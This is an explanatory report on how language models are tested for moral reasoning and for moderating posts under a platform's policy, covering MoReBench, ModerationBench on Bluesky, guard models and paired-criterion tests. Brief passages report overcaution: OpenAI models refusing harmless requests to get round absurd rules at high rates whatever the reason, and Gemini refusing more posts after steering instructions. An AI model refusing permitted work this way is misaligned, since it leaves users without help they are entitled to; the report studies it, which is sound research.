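A language model, GPT-oss-120b, decides whether each response meets each criterion. Measured against human experts' judgements, it had a macro-F1 of 0.76 in its worst category of responses. Two experts grading the same responses agreed at a kappa of 0.75. The scores therefore contain a fair amount of error, but averages over hundreds of dilemmas should be steadier than the result for any single one.

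Most of the published results concern the reasoning that models produce before their final answer. On average, models satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful or illegal advice, but only about half of those about identifying the relevant considerations, reasoning clearly or being helpful. They scored lowest, 48%, on logic, which here means explaining how competing considerations bear on each other. (The 48% is from a table in the paper, but the text discussing that table gives 41.5%.) A model's results on mathematics, coding and general knowledge tests did not predict its *MoReBench* score.

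The rankings are odd enough to raise doubts about the measure. Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied 27% of the logic criteria, while Qwen3-30B, a much smaller model, satisfied 65%. In several families, the smallest or middle-sized model beat the largest. Chiu and colleagues suggest that smaller models need to write out more steps, which gives the grader more to credit. The comparison is also uneven because developers of open models publish the full reasoning, whereas those of closed models such as Gemini generally release only a summary, which may omit points in the original.

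### A more favourable result from the same dilemmas

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that *MoReBench* underrates models because it gave models and philosophers different tasks. The philosophers wrote rubrics listing everything that might matter, while the models wrote ordinary answers, and nobody fits every consideration into an answer. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas, using the philosophers' instructions. The *MoReBench* grader then checked how much of each human rubric appeared in the model's version.

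| Model | Human rubric captured by the model's rubric | Score for an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The frontier models captured 83.6% to 89.0% of the philosophers' content, which is good evidence that they know what tends to matter in a moral dilemma. But Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, captured 86.2%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro and less than three points below the best model. Zhu and Lazar conclude from this that even small models have enough moral knowledge. It could equally mean that the measure is too easy to separate strong judges from weak ones. A list can cover far more ground than an essay, and the capture score counts matches with the human rubric without penalising padding.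 Both explanations may be partly right. In either case, a platform could not use this score to choose between Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Opus 4.6, although the scores for their ordinary answers were 17 points apart.

Zhu and Lazar also argue that the philosophers' rubrics were too demanding. *MoReBench* told its experts to write criteria that most good answers would meet, but many criteria depended on one line of argument or combined several demands. GPT-5.4 flagged such criteria and proposed new wording, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. This process changed 44% of the 11,450 criteria in the public half of the dataset, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

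Scores unsurprisingly go up when the criteria become more general, since a vaguer criterion is easier for any answer to meet. The gap between the best and worst models also shrank, from 11.7 points to 7.6, and Gemma 3 4B, which is half the size of the small Llama, finished slightly ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. *MoReBench* includes deliberately poor answers that experts wrote to test the original rubrics. These answers scored significantly lower than the good ones under the original rubrics, and it would be useful to know whether they still do under the rewritten ones.

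The models' rubrics also had more than twice as many extra points, meaning points the other side had missed, as the philosophers' rubrics. However, the largest group of the models' extra points (2,559 of 5,748) concerned general good practice, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion or framing the dilemma in a balanced way. The philosophers' extra points were more often about particular consequences, such as harm to someone's career or to public trust. For the bus post, noticing who might have said "you cockroach" to whom is more useful than advice to weigh both sides fairly.

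Lazar objects in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that nobody can tell what a score of 60 or 70 on the original test means without a human baseline. The experts' carefully argued essays on 30 dilemmas provide a partial baseline, and they scored only 0.53 to 0.55. *MoReBench* prints a formula that runs from −1 to 1 but describes a scale from 0 to 100 in its text, so 0.53 could mean either 53% of the weight or about 77%. The essays were also only about 500 words long. Even so, experts working on the test fell well short of full marks, so a model's score of 70 does not show that it reasons worse than a philosopher.

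Zhu and Lazar limit their conclusion to structured dilemmas. They accept that a rubric cannot show whether a model's recommendation follows from its argument, and that a model might do well on their test but fail in a messier setting where nobody has pointed out what matters.

### Details that should not matter

A good judge gives the same verdict when only irrelevant details change. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this by putting emotional passages or pictures before moral questions. They collected 60 mild distractors, including passages about a pleasant picnic, getting ready for work and a foul smell. They left out anything that might excuse bad behaviour, such as a death in the family. The questions included 687 dilemmas with an obvious answer, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of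 a hit-and-run.

The paper's headline result is that a distractor can shift a model's judgement by over 30% even when the answer is obvious. This figure comes from one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, and is the average drop in the probability of choosing the action that follows a moral rule, not the share of verdicts that flipped. The pleasant and neutral passages also lowered Llama's probability, so any extra text seems to have disrupted its judgement.

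Other small models reacted more specifically to the mood of the passage. After an unpleasant one, Qwen3 4B became over 20 points more likely to call somebody else's everyday behaviour wrong. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the experiment, showed no significant change when it judged other people, but unpleasant passages made it somewhat less likely to choose the right action for itself in the obvious dilemmas. Judging other people is closer to a moderator's work than choosing how to act.

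Lazar reports more encouraging results from a newer experiment. Lazar's research group generated 1,000 cases and asked models to list the morally relevant facts in each, with and without irrelevant text or an unrelated chat around it. The models found largely the same facts in both versions, although the added text badly confused a very small model with half a billion parameters. The experiment didn't test the models' decisions, so a model could do well on it and still weigh the same facts differently after an unpleasant passage.

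People's verdicts also shift with details whose relevance is debatable. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists several from moral psychology, including how someone frames the outcome and how close the people involved are to each other. It also cites earlier work in which models changed their judgement when researchers only reworded the question. Rewording should never change a verdict, though a close relationship sometimes should. To test this in moderation, a tester has to decide in advance which details the policy treats as irrelevant. For the bus post, the bus number and the writer's spelling should make no difference, but an earlier comment in the thread might.

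### What models do when asked to break a rule

Philosophy Bench, by Benedict Brady, tests how models act when a user asks for something ethically doubtful. According to The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, it has 100 everyday scenarios. In one, a sales executive demands confidential customer data before a deadline. In another, a doctor wants to bypass protocol to enrol a child in a cancer study. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro classify each response by majority vote, according to whether it leans towards following duties or getting the best outcome.

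The models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.7 went along with only 24% of requests that would violate a duty and tended to refuse a task rather than be dishonest. Grok 4.2 carried out many requests that other models refused. The GPT-5 family made the fewest outright mistakes, with an error rate of 12.8%, but mostly avoided moral language and deferred to the user. These models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so newer models may rank differently.

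Most of these results describe a model's character more than its accuracy, because preferring duties to outcomes isn't an error. They also rely on judges from three of the four companies whose models the benchmark tests. The most relevant result for moderation is how far instructions changed a model's behaviour. Gemini 3.1 Pro shifted most when instructed to reason from duties or from outcomes, which might make it easier for a platform to steer. But it also refused more requests after any such instruction, and someone else must review any post that a moderation model refuses to judge.

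### From moral judgement to a platform's rule

A moderation model has to decide whether a post breaks the platform's policy, which can differ from whether the post is morally wrong. Mocking a stranger's haircut is unkind, but a policy that bans only hate speech allows it. If a platform banned certain insults even when quoted, it would have to remove the bus post, even if its writer deserves sympathy.

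Ordinary test scores can fail to show this difference. Suppose the policy and common moral opinion give the same answer on 90 posts out of 100. A model that ignores the policy and follows moral opinion will score 90%. Only the other ten posts can show whether it applied the policy, so a test needs many more of them than a random sample would contain. The toll-booth item is a small example of the same problem, because the models got the verdict right while answering a different question.

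A few of the moral tests give the model a standard to apply. *MoReBench* has 150 extra cases that require the model to reason within a named ethical theory. Average scores ranged from 56.7% for contractarianism, which derives moral rules from what self-interested people would agree to, to 65.9% for Kant's ethics of duty. Individual models' scores varied far more, from 27% to 72% on contractarianism. RIET Lab's *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (2026) also found low scores when twelve frontier models had to supply the intermediate steps of an argument. Based on follow-up experiments, the paper attributes a large share of the failures to the required output format and the framing of the task. A rigid answer format could cause similar failures in a moderation model.

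A model's knowledge of a principle may also tell us little about how well it applies that principle to a case. MINT Lab describes a comparison of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both now very old, in which the values the models endorsed in a questionnaire explained between 1% and 10% of the variation in their judgements of concrete situations, compared with between 17% and 38% for people. A model that can recite the exception for quoted insults might still fail to apply it, so its ability to apply the exception should be tested separately.

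The material in these tests also differs from what moderators see. Chiu and colleagues removed dilemmas that contained discrimination or vulgar language, which moderators spend much of their time on. Snoswell and colleagues found that almost all of the 69 evaluations give the model a case with the morally relevant features already picked out. Only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. The moderator who saw one image of the Argentine poem needed that ability far more than knowledge of ethical theory.

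Moral judgement still matters where a policy leaves something open, as Meta's does with the word "clear", and where applying a rule literally would defeat its purpose. Lazar describes an experiment in which users asked for help getting around unjust or absurd rules when helping would hurt nobody. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the user had a good reason, while Claude and Gemini distinguished somewhat better between the two. A platform will usually want a moderation model to follow its rules without questioning them, but a model that never takes a rule's purpose into account would probably repeat Facebook's mistake with the "cowardly bot" comment.

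## Testing models on real posts under a platform's policy

The most direct way to test whether a model can apply a platform's policy is to give it the policy and real posts, then compare its answers with those of careful people. Outside researchers could rarely do this because the large platforms keep their moderation decisions private. Bluesky, a Twitter-like social network with nearly 40 million users, publishes its posts and moderation decisions. In September 2026, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* introduced ModerationBench, a test of about 4,000 posts built from these records.

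Bluesky mostly moderates by attaching labels to posts. By default, the app hides posts labelled "rude", puts a warning over those labelled "intolerant", and shows those labelled "nudity" normally (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026, *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*). A post therefore counts as a violation in ModerationBench if it should carry a label, which is a lower bar than warranting removal. Six of the benchmark's nine labels concern sexual images, gore or self-harm. The other three (rude, intolerant and threat) depend more on judging what someone meant.

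### Four samples of posts

| Sample | How the researchers chose the posts | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Drawn at random from everything posted between March and December 2025 | 2.7% |
| Moderated | Already labelled by Bluesky, in equal numbers for each of the nine labels | 83.7% |
| Near-moderated | Unlabelled, but the closest matches in text and image to the moderated posts | 34.6% |
| Safe | Published by verified news media, universities, governments and similar organisations | 0% |

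The random sample shows how a model would perform on ordinary traffic, but it contains very few violations. The moderated sample contains hundreds, all of kinds that Bluesky already catches. The near-moderated sample is meant to capture violations that Bluesky missed, along with permitted posts that resemble violations. The safe sample tests whether a model raises false alarms.

Two of the paper's authors labelled every post independently, and a third settled their disagreements. They first practised on 100 posts and wrote rules for edge cases such as artistic nudity and figurative threats. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.813, which is high for this kind of work. But that figure pools samples where nearly every post is permitted with one where nearly every post is a violation, and these are easy to tell apart. Within the moderated sample, they disagreed on 163 of 1,000 posts. If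 each of them flagged about as many posts as were finally labelled violations, their kappa there was only about 0.4. In the random sample, they disagreed on 31 posts, more than the 27 finally labelled violations. Most disagreements concerned rudeness, intolerance and threats, and no professional moderator took part.

### Why the same model scores 0.92 and 0.60

The researchers gave each model Bluesky's full policy and asked it to choose a label or pass the post. The table shows results for Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 Terra, the two best open models (which anyone can download and run) and Bluesky's own system. The last row shows the calculated score for a program that flags every post.

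| System | Precision, random | Recall, random | F1, random | F1, moderated | F1, near-moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 4 (open) | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 3.5 (open) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Bluesky | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Flagging everything | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.51 |

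The four models' high, similar scores on the moderated posts are weak evidence that they are excellent or equally good. Five in six of these posts are violations, so a program that flagged everything would score 0.91, and a score of 0.92 is barely better. Bluesky also scores 0.91 on this sample, because the sample consists of posts it had flagged.

The models did much worse on the random posts. The paper's percentages imply that they judged 988 of these posts, of which 24 were violations. Gemini caught 16 violations, missed eight, and wrongly flagged 13 other posts. GPT-5.6 Terra caught 14 and wrongly flagged 31 posts, while Gemma 4 caught 16 and wrongly flagged 22. At Gemini's rate, a million posts would produce about 13,000 wrong flags.

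Part of the gap between 0.92 and 0.60 comes from how common violations are in each sample. If Gemini kept the error rates it had on random posts but 84% of the posts were violations, its F1 would rise to about 0.80. The rest comes from differences between the violations in the two samples. Gemini recognised 97% of those Bluesky had already flagged but only 67% of those in the random sample. The moderated sample is mostly sexual and graphic images, which are relatively easy to recognise. In the random sample, 17 of the 27 violations fell outside the categories Bluesky labels automatically, according to Singh and colleagues.

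The high score also does not show how the models treat permitted posts that look bad. When Bluesky had flagged a post that the authors considered permitted, Gemini agreed with Bluesky about two-thirds of the time.

The safe sample is a poor test of over-flagging because its posts come from news agencies and universities, which don't post profanity or dark jokes. None of the four models flagged any posts in it, although GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged about 3% of the permitted posts in the random sample. Of the four samples, the near-moderated one is probably the most useful for comparing models, since it has plenty of violations and a model that flagged everything would score only 0.51.

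Results from other studies of Bluesky can look better because of how the studies choose their posts. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Naveed and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on posts that Bluesky had labelled rude, intolerant or threatening, along with random unlabelled ones. Recall ranged from 72% to 98%, and the models correctly allowed 91% to 100% of the permitted posts. For rudeness, these figures cover only posts on which Bluesky and both human annotators agreed. GPT-4o, for example, caught 96% of the rude posts and allowed 96% of the permitted ones. On a stream where 2.4% of posts were violations, a model with those rates would have a precision of 37% and an F1 of about 0.54, well within the range of the ModerationBench scores. Chou and colleagues also counted a post as flagged whenever the cloud provider's content filter blocked it. That happened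 to 255 posts in GPT-5's test on threats, so some of the model's recall is due to the filter.

Hate speech researchers had found the same problem with older systems. *NaijaHate* (2024) reports that hateful posts made up 0.16% of Nigerian Twitter but 31% of the usual English test sets. *HateDay* (2024) drew random posts from a single day on Twitter and found that testing on the standard datasets greatly overestimates how well detectors work.

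ModerationBench avoids this mistake, but its random sample is too small to rank the models with confidence. The sample contains 24 violations, so a measured recall of 67% is compatible with a true recall of about 47% to 82%. Gemini's lead over Gemma 4 comes from nine fewer false positives. Researchers would have to label tens of thousands of random posts to measure recall on ordinary traffic to within a few percentage points.

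### Checking Bluesky's own score

The paper's main finding is that Gemini's F1 on random posts was 0.60, nearly three times Bluesky's 0.22. But its figures for Bluesky are inconsistent. The share of random posts that Bluesky flagged is 0.6% in one table and 0.3% in another, which also gives its recall as 0.12.

Singh and colleagues, several of whom also worked on ModerationBench, give the counts for what appear to be the same posts. The 1,000 posts contained 27 violations, and Bluesky had labelled six of these and no other posts, giving it a recall of 0.22 and an F1 of 0.36. Both papers include the figure 0.22, but it is a recall in one and an F1 in the other. The lower figures fit three violations caught out of 24, in 988 posts. Most likely, the researchers left out 12 posts containing video, which they did not test the models on. According to the dataset's page, *ModerationBench*, the collection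 does include video posts. Three of the missing 12 would then be violations that Bluesky had caught.

Leaving out video is reasonable in a test of models that read text and images, but it halves the number of violations Bluesky is credited with catching. Even if Gemini had caught all three and made no further mistakes, its F1 would be 0.64, less than double Bluesky's 0.36.

The comparison also measures coverage more than judgement. Bluesky sends images to Hive, a commercial classifier that scores them for things like nudity and blood, and software attaches a label when a score passes a fixed threshold. Half of all "porn" labels appear within 5.5 seconds of the post. According to Bluesky's *2025 Transparency Report Overview*, trained people decide cases that need context or nuance. They mostly see posts that users have reported, and the median "rude" label arrives after 8.4 days. Bluesky caught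 six posts in the random sample, and all six carried automatic labels. The language models read every post in the sample, but moderators probably never saw most of the violations that Bluesky missed. This is a real advantage of the models, but it doesn't show that they judge a post better than a moderator who has read it.

### Written rules in the prompt

Bluesky's policy runs to about 3,000 words, compared with 26,000 for Meta's. The researchers divided it into three parts to find out what each contributes:

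- label definitions of a sentence each, such as that a rude post is crude or disrespectful "without constructive purpose"
- reasons, taken from Bluesky's community guidelines, which set out the platform's principles and the kinds of expression it protects
- detailed rules on what each label covers and what it leaves out, for instance that swearing at a situation instead of a person is not rude

Models that received only the definitions flagged far more posts than the human annotators did. Adding the reasons reduced this over-flagging for most models, though not for Gemma 3 or Mistral. Adding the detailed rules reduced it for every model, roughly halving the number of flags and raising F1 by up to 25%. When a prompt already contained the rules, adding the reasons made some models flag slightly more posts.

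These improvements came from a small number of changed verdicts. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 gave the same answer on about 95% of random posts whichever version of the policy they received. But the remaining 5% is about twice the number of violations in the sample, so changing that many verdicts can greatly affect a model's precision.

The experiment shows that precise rules help, but it is weaker evidence about rules for difficult value judgements. Bluesky doesn't publish the instructions its moderators use, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet write detailed rules based on Hive's documentation, which is about images. These rules are very specific about underwear and wounds, but give rudeness, intolerance and threats only a few sentences of general guidance each. Fuller guidance on insults might help more, or it might not make the hard cases any easier.

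Including the full policy in the prompt costs little. Running the whole benchmark that way cost $41 for Gemini and $63 for GPT-5.6 Terra, or between one and two cents a post. With only the definitions, it cost $26 for Gemini and $17 for Terra. Gemma 4 processed about 49 posts a minute with the full policy and 61 with only the definitions.

### Past decisions instead of rules

A platform could also show a model its past decisions and let the model generalise from them, much as common-law courts reason from precedent. To test this, the researchers gave the models the label definitions, ten posts that Bluesky had given each label, and ten safe posts, but no detailed rules or reasons for the decisions. They chose the examples at random, by how typical they were of their label, or by how closely they resembled the post under review.

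Typical examples worked best. With them, Gemini's F1 on random posts was 0.59, almost the same as with the full policy. GPT-5.6 Terra's went from 0.41 to 0.42, and Gemma 4's fell from 0.52 to 0.47. Although these two models' scores changed little, both flagged far more posts. Gemma 4 caught 22 of the 24 violations instead of 16, but it wrongly flagged 48 posts instead of 22. GPT-5.6 Terra caught 21 instead of 14 and wrongly flagged 56 instead of 31.

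The past cases most similar to the post being judged did the most harm as examples. Across ten models, the false positive rate on random posts was 13.6% with typical examples, 17.2% with random ones and 28.7% with similar ones. The most common mistake was to call a permitted post rude. The choice of safe examples may partly explain this. They came from the organisations' accounts, so nearly every informal or angry post in the prompt was a violation, which could easily lead a model to treat such posts as violations.

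A later experiment fits this explanation. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested fast models that return a choice and a probability instead of text. They pooled 3,689 ModerationBench posts, replaced the images with captions, and showed each model the five most similar posts, safe or unsafe, with their human labels. The better model, Jev, improved from an F1 of 0.73 to 0.79. Here the similar cases included permitted posts that resembled violations, so they could show the model how the two differed.

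Other features of that experiment may also have helped. The five examples came from the benchmark itself, so a post from a university would tend to retrieve other posts from organisations, all of them safe. Without any examples, a different captioning program raised Jev's score from 0.73 to 0.79, so the wording of an image description mattered about as much as the examples. Jev's scores can't be compared with Gemini's 0.60 on random posts, because 30% of the pooled posts were violations.

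Examples are also expensive, especially when they contain images. Typical examples raised the cost of the benchmark to $113 for Gemini and $2,001, or about 50 cents a post, for GPT-5.6 Terra. Gemma 4 slowed to about ten posts a minute. Google's filters blocked up to 11.4% of the moderated posts when the prompt contained examples, apparently because some of the examples were explicit. With written rules, refusals never exceeded 0.7%. For most platforms, written rules are the better starting point. It might be worth adding a few well-chosen precedents for the most troublesome labels, including permitted posts that look like violations. However, neither study tested exactly that combination on random posts.

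### Guard models under someone else's policy

The two guard models that the researchers tested, Llama Guard 4 and Mistral's Shieldstral, did worse on random posts than general-purpose models from the same families. Llama Guard 4 has its own fixed list of harms, while Shieldstral is supposed to follow whatever policy it is given.

| Model | Policy | Flagged, of 988 | Violations caught, of 24 | F1 |
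|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Its own | 114 | 10 | 0.14 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Bluesky's | 74 | 12 | 0.24 |
| Llama 4 | Bluesky's | 66 | 20 | 0.44 |
| Shieldstral | Bluesky's | 338 | 23 | 0.13 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Bluesky's | 96 | 21 | 0.35 |

(The counts are reconstructed from the paper's percentages.) Llama Guard also flagged 15% of the posts from news agencies, universities and other organisations when using its own list of harms. Some of its errors under that list occurred because Llama Guard and Bluesky prohibit different things. But giving it Bluesky's policy solved only part of the problem. It still passed targeted insults that the policy explicitly defines as rude, while Llama 4 followed the definition.

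Training on one set of categories seems to make a model less able to adopt another. The results in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) also support this. It tested guard models under five image policies, and a version of Llama Guard scored 100 under one, 42 under another and zero under the other three.

Shieldstral can read a new policy, and it caught 23 of the 24 violations, but it flagged a third of all the posts. Comparing it with Mistral Small is somewhat unfair, because Shieldstral has 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and Mistral Small has 24 billion. Shieldstral also answered a separate question about each of ten labels, which gave it ten chances to raise a false alarm. A platform might get better results by raising the score at which Shieldstral flags a post, but the researchers tested only the default setting.

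### How models disagree

Models given the same policy usually chose the same label. They disagreed most on the moderated posts, where Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 scored 0.78 on Gwet's AC1, a measure of agreement that, like kappa, corrects for chance.

The researchers then asked the models to quote the policy passages that supported their verdicts. When Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 agreed on a label, they cited much the same passages, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between how often each model cited them. When they disagreed, the correlation fell to 0.58. For example, Gemma 4 labelled the post "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie" a threat and quoted the ban on promoting violence, while Qwen 3.5 allowed it and quoted the protection for vigorous debate. When Gemma 4 called a post rude and Qwen 3.5 allowed it, Gemma 4 tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen 3.5 the exceptions.

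The post about the insult on the bus could divide them in the same way. "Cockroach" is plainly a dehumanizing comparison, which Bluesky's policy prohibits, but the policy also requires the reader to consider intent before calling something hate speech. Two models could each quote the policy accurately and reach opposite verdicts.

Human reviewers did not resolve these disagreements. When only one model flagged rudeness, two of the authors agreed 60% of the time on which model had cited the better supporting passage, but only 40% of the time on which had given the better verdict. The conflicting passages may be more useful to a policy team than the verdicts, because they show where the policy needs a rule about which passage takes priority. Like other reasons given after a verdict, the passages are only weak evidence of how the models reach their verdicts.

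### Replies without their threads

ModerationBench's main weakness as a test of nuanced judgement is that people and models saw each post on its own. Singh and colleagues report that the human annotators agreed with 89% of Bluesky's "threat" labels, but only 67% of its "intolerant" labels and 51% of its "rude" ones. Of the posts labelled rude, 97% were replies. Bluesky's moderators may have seen the rest of the conversation, which the annotators often noted they needed. Some decisions that the benchmark counts as Bluesky's false positives could therefore be correct, and a model that agrees with them scores lower.

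Judging a post without its thread affects the labels that depend most on values. A platform testing a model for its own use can and should give the thread to both the annotators and the model.

Bluesky's rules are also unusually short and apply to everyone, whereas on Reddit each community writes its own. PluRule, a Reddit benchmark that Mazzoni and Failla also used, pairs a comment that broke a community's rule with one from the same discussion that didn't. A model scores a point by naming the broken rule or correctly saying that there was none. With the discussion and other context in its prompt, GPT-5.2 scored 57.7%, compared with the 50% it would have scored by answering "no rules broken" every time.

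## Checking that the model applies the rule it was given

A model whose verdicts match the reference labels may be applying the policy or just flagging whatever sounds unpleasant. Both approaches give the same answer on most posts, so an ordinary accuracy score barely distinguishes them. They differ on posts like the one about the insult on the bus, where the words are ugly but the rule may allow them.

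A tester can check whether a model applies the rule it was given by having it judge the same post twice, under two rules that should lead to different verdicts. If the model's verdict doesn't depend on the rule, it will be the same both times, so one of the two must be wrong.

### Three criteria and six scores

Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, built a paired test of this kind. Most moderation datasets merge several kinds of harm into a single label, so the researchers wrote a separate short policy for each of three criteria:

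- **Wording.** A text is a violation if its offensive or otherwise sensitive expressions are explicit, repeated, severe or dominant. Mild or passing ones are acceptable.
- **Intent.** A text is a violation if its author personally expresses, endorses or encourages harmful behaviour. Quoting or criticising such behaviour is acceptable.
- **Instructions.** A text is a violation if it contains usable guidance for causing harm, or details specific enough to imitate. Merely asking for guidance is acceptable.

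The test needed a reference label for every text under each criterion. Human labelling on that scale would have been expensive, so GPT-4.1 scored each text from 0 to 10 on six features, without seeing the criteria. The researchers call these scores DECO, short for Diagnostic Evaluation of Content. The last column below gives plausible scores for the bus post, which was not part of the study.

| Feature | What a high score means | Bus post |
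|---|---|---|
| Sensitive wording | Harmful expressions dominate the text | 5 |
| Harmful theme | The text is about harm, such as violence or abuse | 5 |
| Support | The author approves of or encourages what the text describes | 0 |
| Steps | The text gives practical instructions | 0 |
| Vivid detail | The description is concrete and sensory | 3 |
| Distance | The author criticises, rejects or neutrally reports what the text describes | 7 |

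Fixed formulas then turn the scores into labels. A text is a violation of:

- the wording criterion if sensitive wording > 2
- the intent criterion if harmful theme > 3, support > 3, and support − distance > 2
- the instructions criterion if harmful theme > 3, and either steps > 4 or vivid detail > 4

The bus post breaks the wording criterion because 5 is more than 2. The allowance for passing mentions doesn't apply, since the insult takes up much of a very short post. But the post satisfies the intent criterion, because the writer shows no support for the insult. If a model flags the post under both criteria because it contains the word "cockroach", or passes it under both because the writer seems sympathetic, it will get one verdict right without having applied both rules.

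The label depends on whether GPT-4.1 identifies that the writer is repeating someone else's words. If it classified the insult as the writer's own, it might score support at 8 and distance at 0. The formula would then label the post a violation of the intent criterion, and the test would penalise any model that interpreted the post correctly.

### What the models got wrong

Zhang and colleagues tested four models on four existing datasets. The two strongest, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now well behind the frontier. Judged by the original merged labels, the models looked capable. On Civil Comments, a collection of online comments, Gemini found 92% of the violations. The results for 20,000 of those comments looked quite different with the criteria separated:

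| Model | Wording: accuracy | Wording: recall | Intent: accuracy | Intent: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 91% | 92% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63% | 94% | 91% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58% | 92% | 89% | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 61% | 83% | 75% | 52% |

Gemini was 92% accurate at judging intent but found only a quarter of the hostile comments. Its accuracy was high because few comments were hostile. Given these two figures, hostile comments can have made up at most about 11% of the total, so a program that labelled every comment as not hostile would have been at least 89% accurate.

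On wording, Gemini made the opposite mistake. Its accuracy was 57% and its recall 91%, so it must have wrongly flagged at least 43% of the comments with acceptable wording. The datasets included the saying "Life is a bitch but every dog has its day", which at least one model wrongly flagged for its wording.

The paired results count a model as correct only if it gives the right verdict under both criteria:

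| Model (Civil Comments) | Wording and intent, same label | Wording and intent, different labels | Intent and instructions, different labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 72% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46% | 74% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52% | 66% | 28% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51% | 42% | 31% |

The bus post belongs in the middle column, with the posts on which the two criteria call for different verdicts. The larger models did fairly well on these posts, but a model could also do well on them by flagging nearly everything for wording and almost nothing for intent. Gemini came close to doing this, which is why it did so badly when the two criteria called for the same verdict. A tester should therefore report results for both kinds of post.

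The low scores in the last column have more than one cause. Very few of these comments contain instructions, so most of the pairs are hostile comments that a model should flag for intent and pass for instructions. Gemini got 25% of the pairs right, which matches its recall on intent and suggests it passed most hostile comments under both criteria. Llama found 62% of the hostile comments but got only 28% of the pairs right, so it apparently flagged many of them for instructions they didn't contain. Zhang and colleagues describe the general problem as merging intent and instructions into one judgement, which fits Llama better than Gemini because Gemini mostly missed the hostility.

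The models scored worst on Toxic-Chat, a set of messages to chatbots. They got between 6% and 17% of the pairs right when the intent and instructions criteria led to different verdicts. In one message, a user asked how to kill a person and get away with it. Llama flagged it under the instructions criterion, although the user only asked for instructions and gave none. A chatbot company might well want that message flagged, but the rule in the prompt allowed it.

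### How far to trust labels from another model

The study's main weakness is that its reference labels came from GPT-4.1's scores. To check these labels, five people with backgrounds in language-processing research labelled 200 texts without seeing the scores or the models' answers. The sample deliberately included many texts on which the criteria differ.

| Criterion | Agreement between two people | Agreement between a person and DECO | Agreement between the majority and DECO |
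|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 70% | 77% | 82% |
| Intent | 71% | 80% | 84% |
| Instructions | 83% | 92% | 98% |

DECO appears to agree with annotators better than they agree with each other, but the study measured the two kinds of agreement differently. When one annotator answered "uncertain" and another did not, the study counted a disagreement between them, but it left uncertain answers out of the comparison with DECO.

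The last column roughly shows how high a good model could score. If DECO's errors on different criteria are independent, a model that always agreed with the human majority would get about 69% of the wording–intent pairs right (0.82 × 0.84) and 82% of the intent–instructions pairs. When the labels differ, the larger models score 66% to 74% on wording and intent, which is therefore about as high as this test can measure. The scores of 25% to 31% on intent and instructions are much too low for label errors at that rate to explain, and they stayed low when Zhang and colleagues tried stricter and looser thresholds.

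Some of the missed violations are still debatable. In one comment labelled hostile in DECO, the writer says that Somali immigrants have failed economically and asks why Canada would want more of them. The comment is plainly prejudiced, but the policy given to the models concerns encouraging or endorsing harmful behaviour, and a careful reader could decide that it does neither. The annotators had a page of guidelines with examples, while the models had two sentences. The instructions formula is also flawed, because a victim's vivid account of an assault could count as instructions just because it is detailed.

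The study is good evidence that a high score on merged labels doesn't show that a model is applying a particular rule. Its estimates of how often each model fails are much less certain.

### Removing a rule or adding an exception

A simpler paired test needs no content scores. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) gave small models a list of rules and conversations that each broke one of them, then deleted only the broken rule. The verdict should then change to "safe". It did so 82% of the time for Qwen3-4B when the model reasoned before answering, but only 36% of the time for DynaGuard-8B, a guard model trained to follow whatever policy it receives. The two models had nearly the same F1 with the full list (55% and 57%), so an ordinary test would hardly have distinguished them. Shuffling the rules, which should not affect the verdict, reduced DynaGuard's accuracy from 82% to 74%.

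*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) uses paired testing for images, and gives credit only if the model judges the same image correctly under both policies. A platform can do the same with its own rules. To test the exception for quoted insults, it could collect posts that clearly condemn the insult they repeat, and run each post with and without the exception in the prompt. The model should allow the posts when the exception is included and flag them when it is not.

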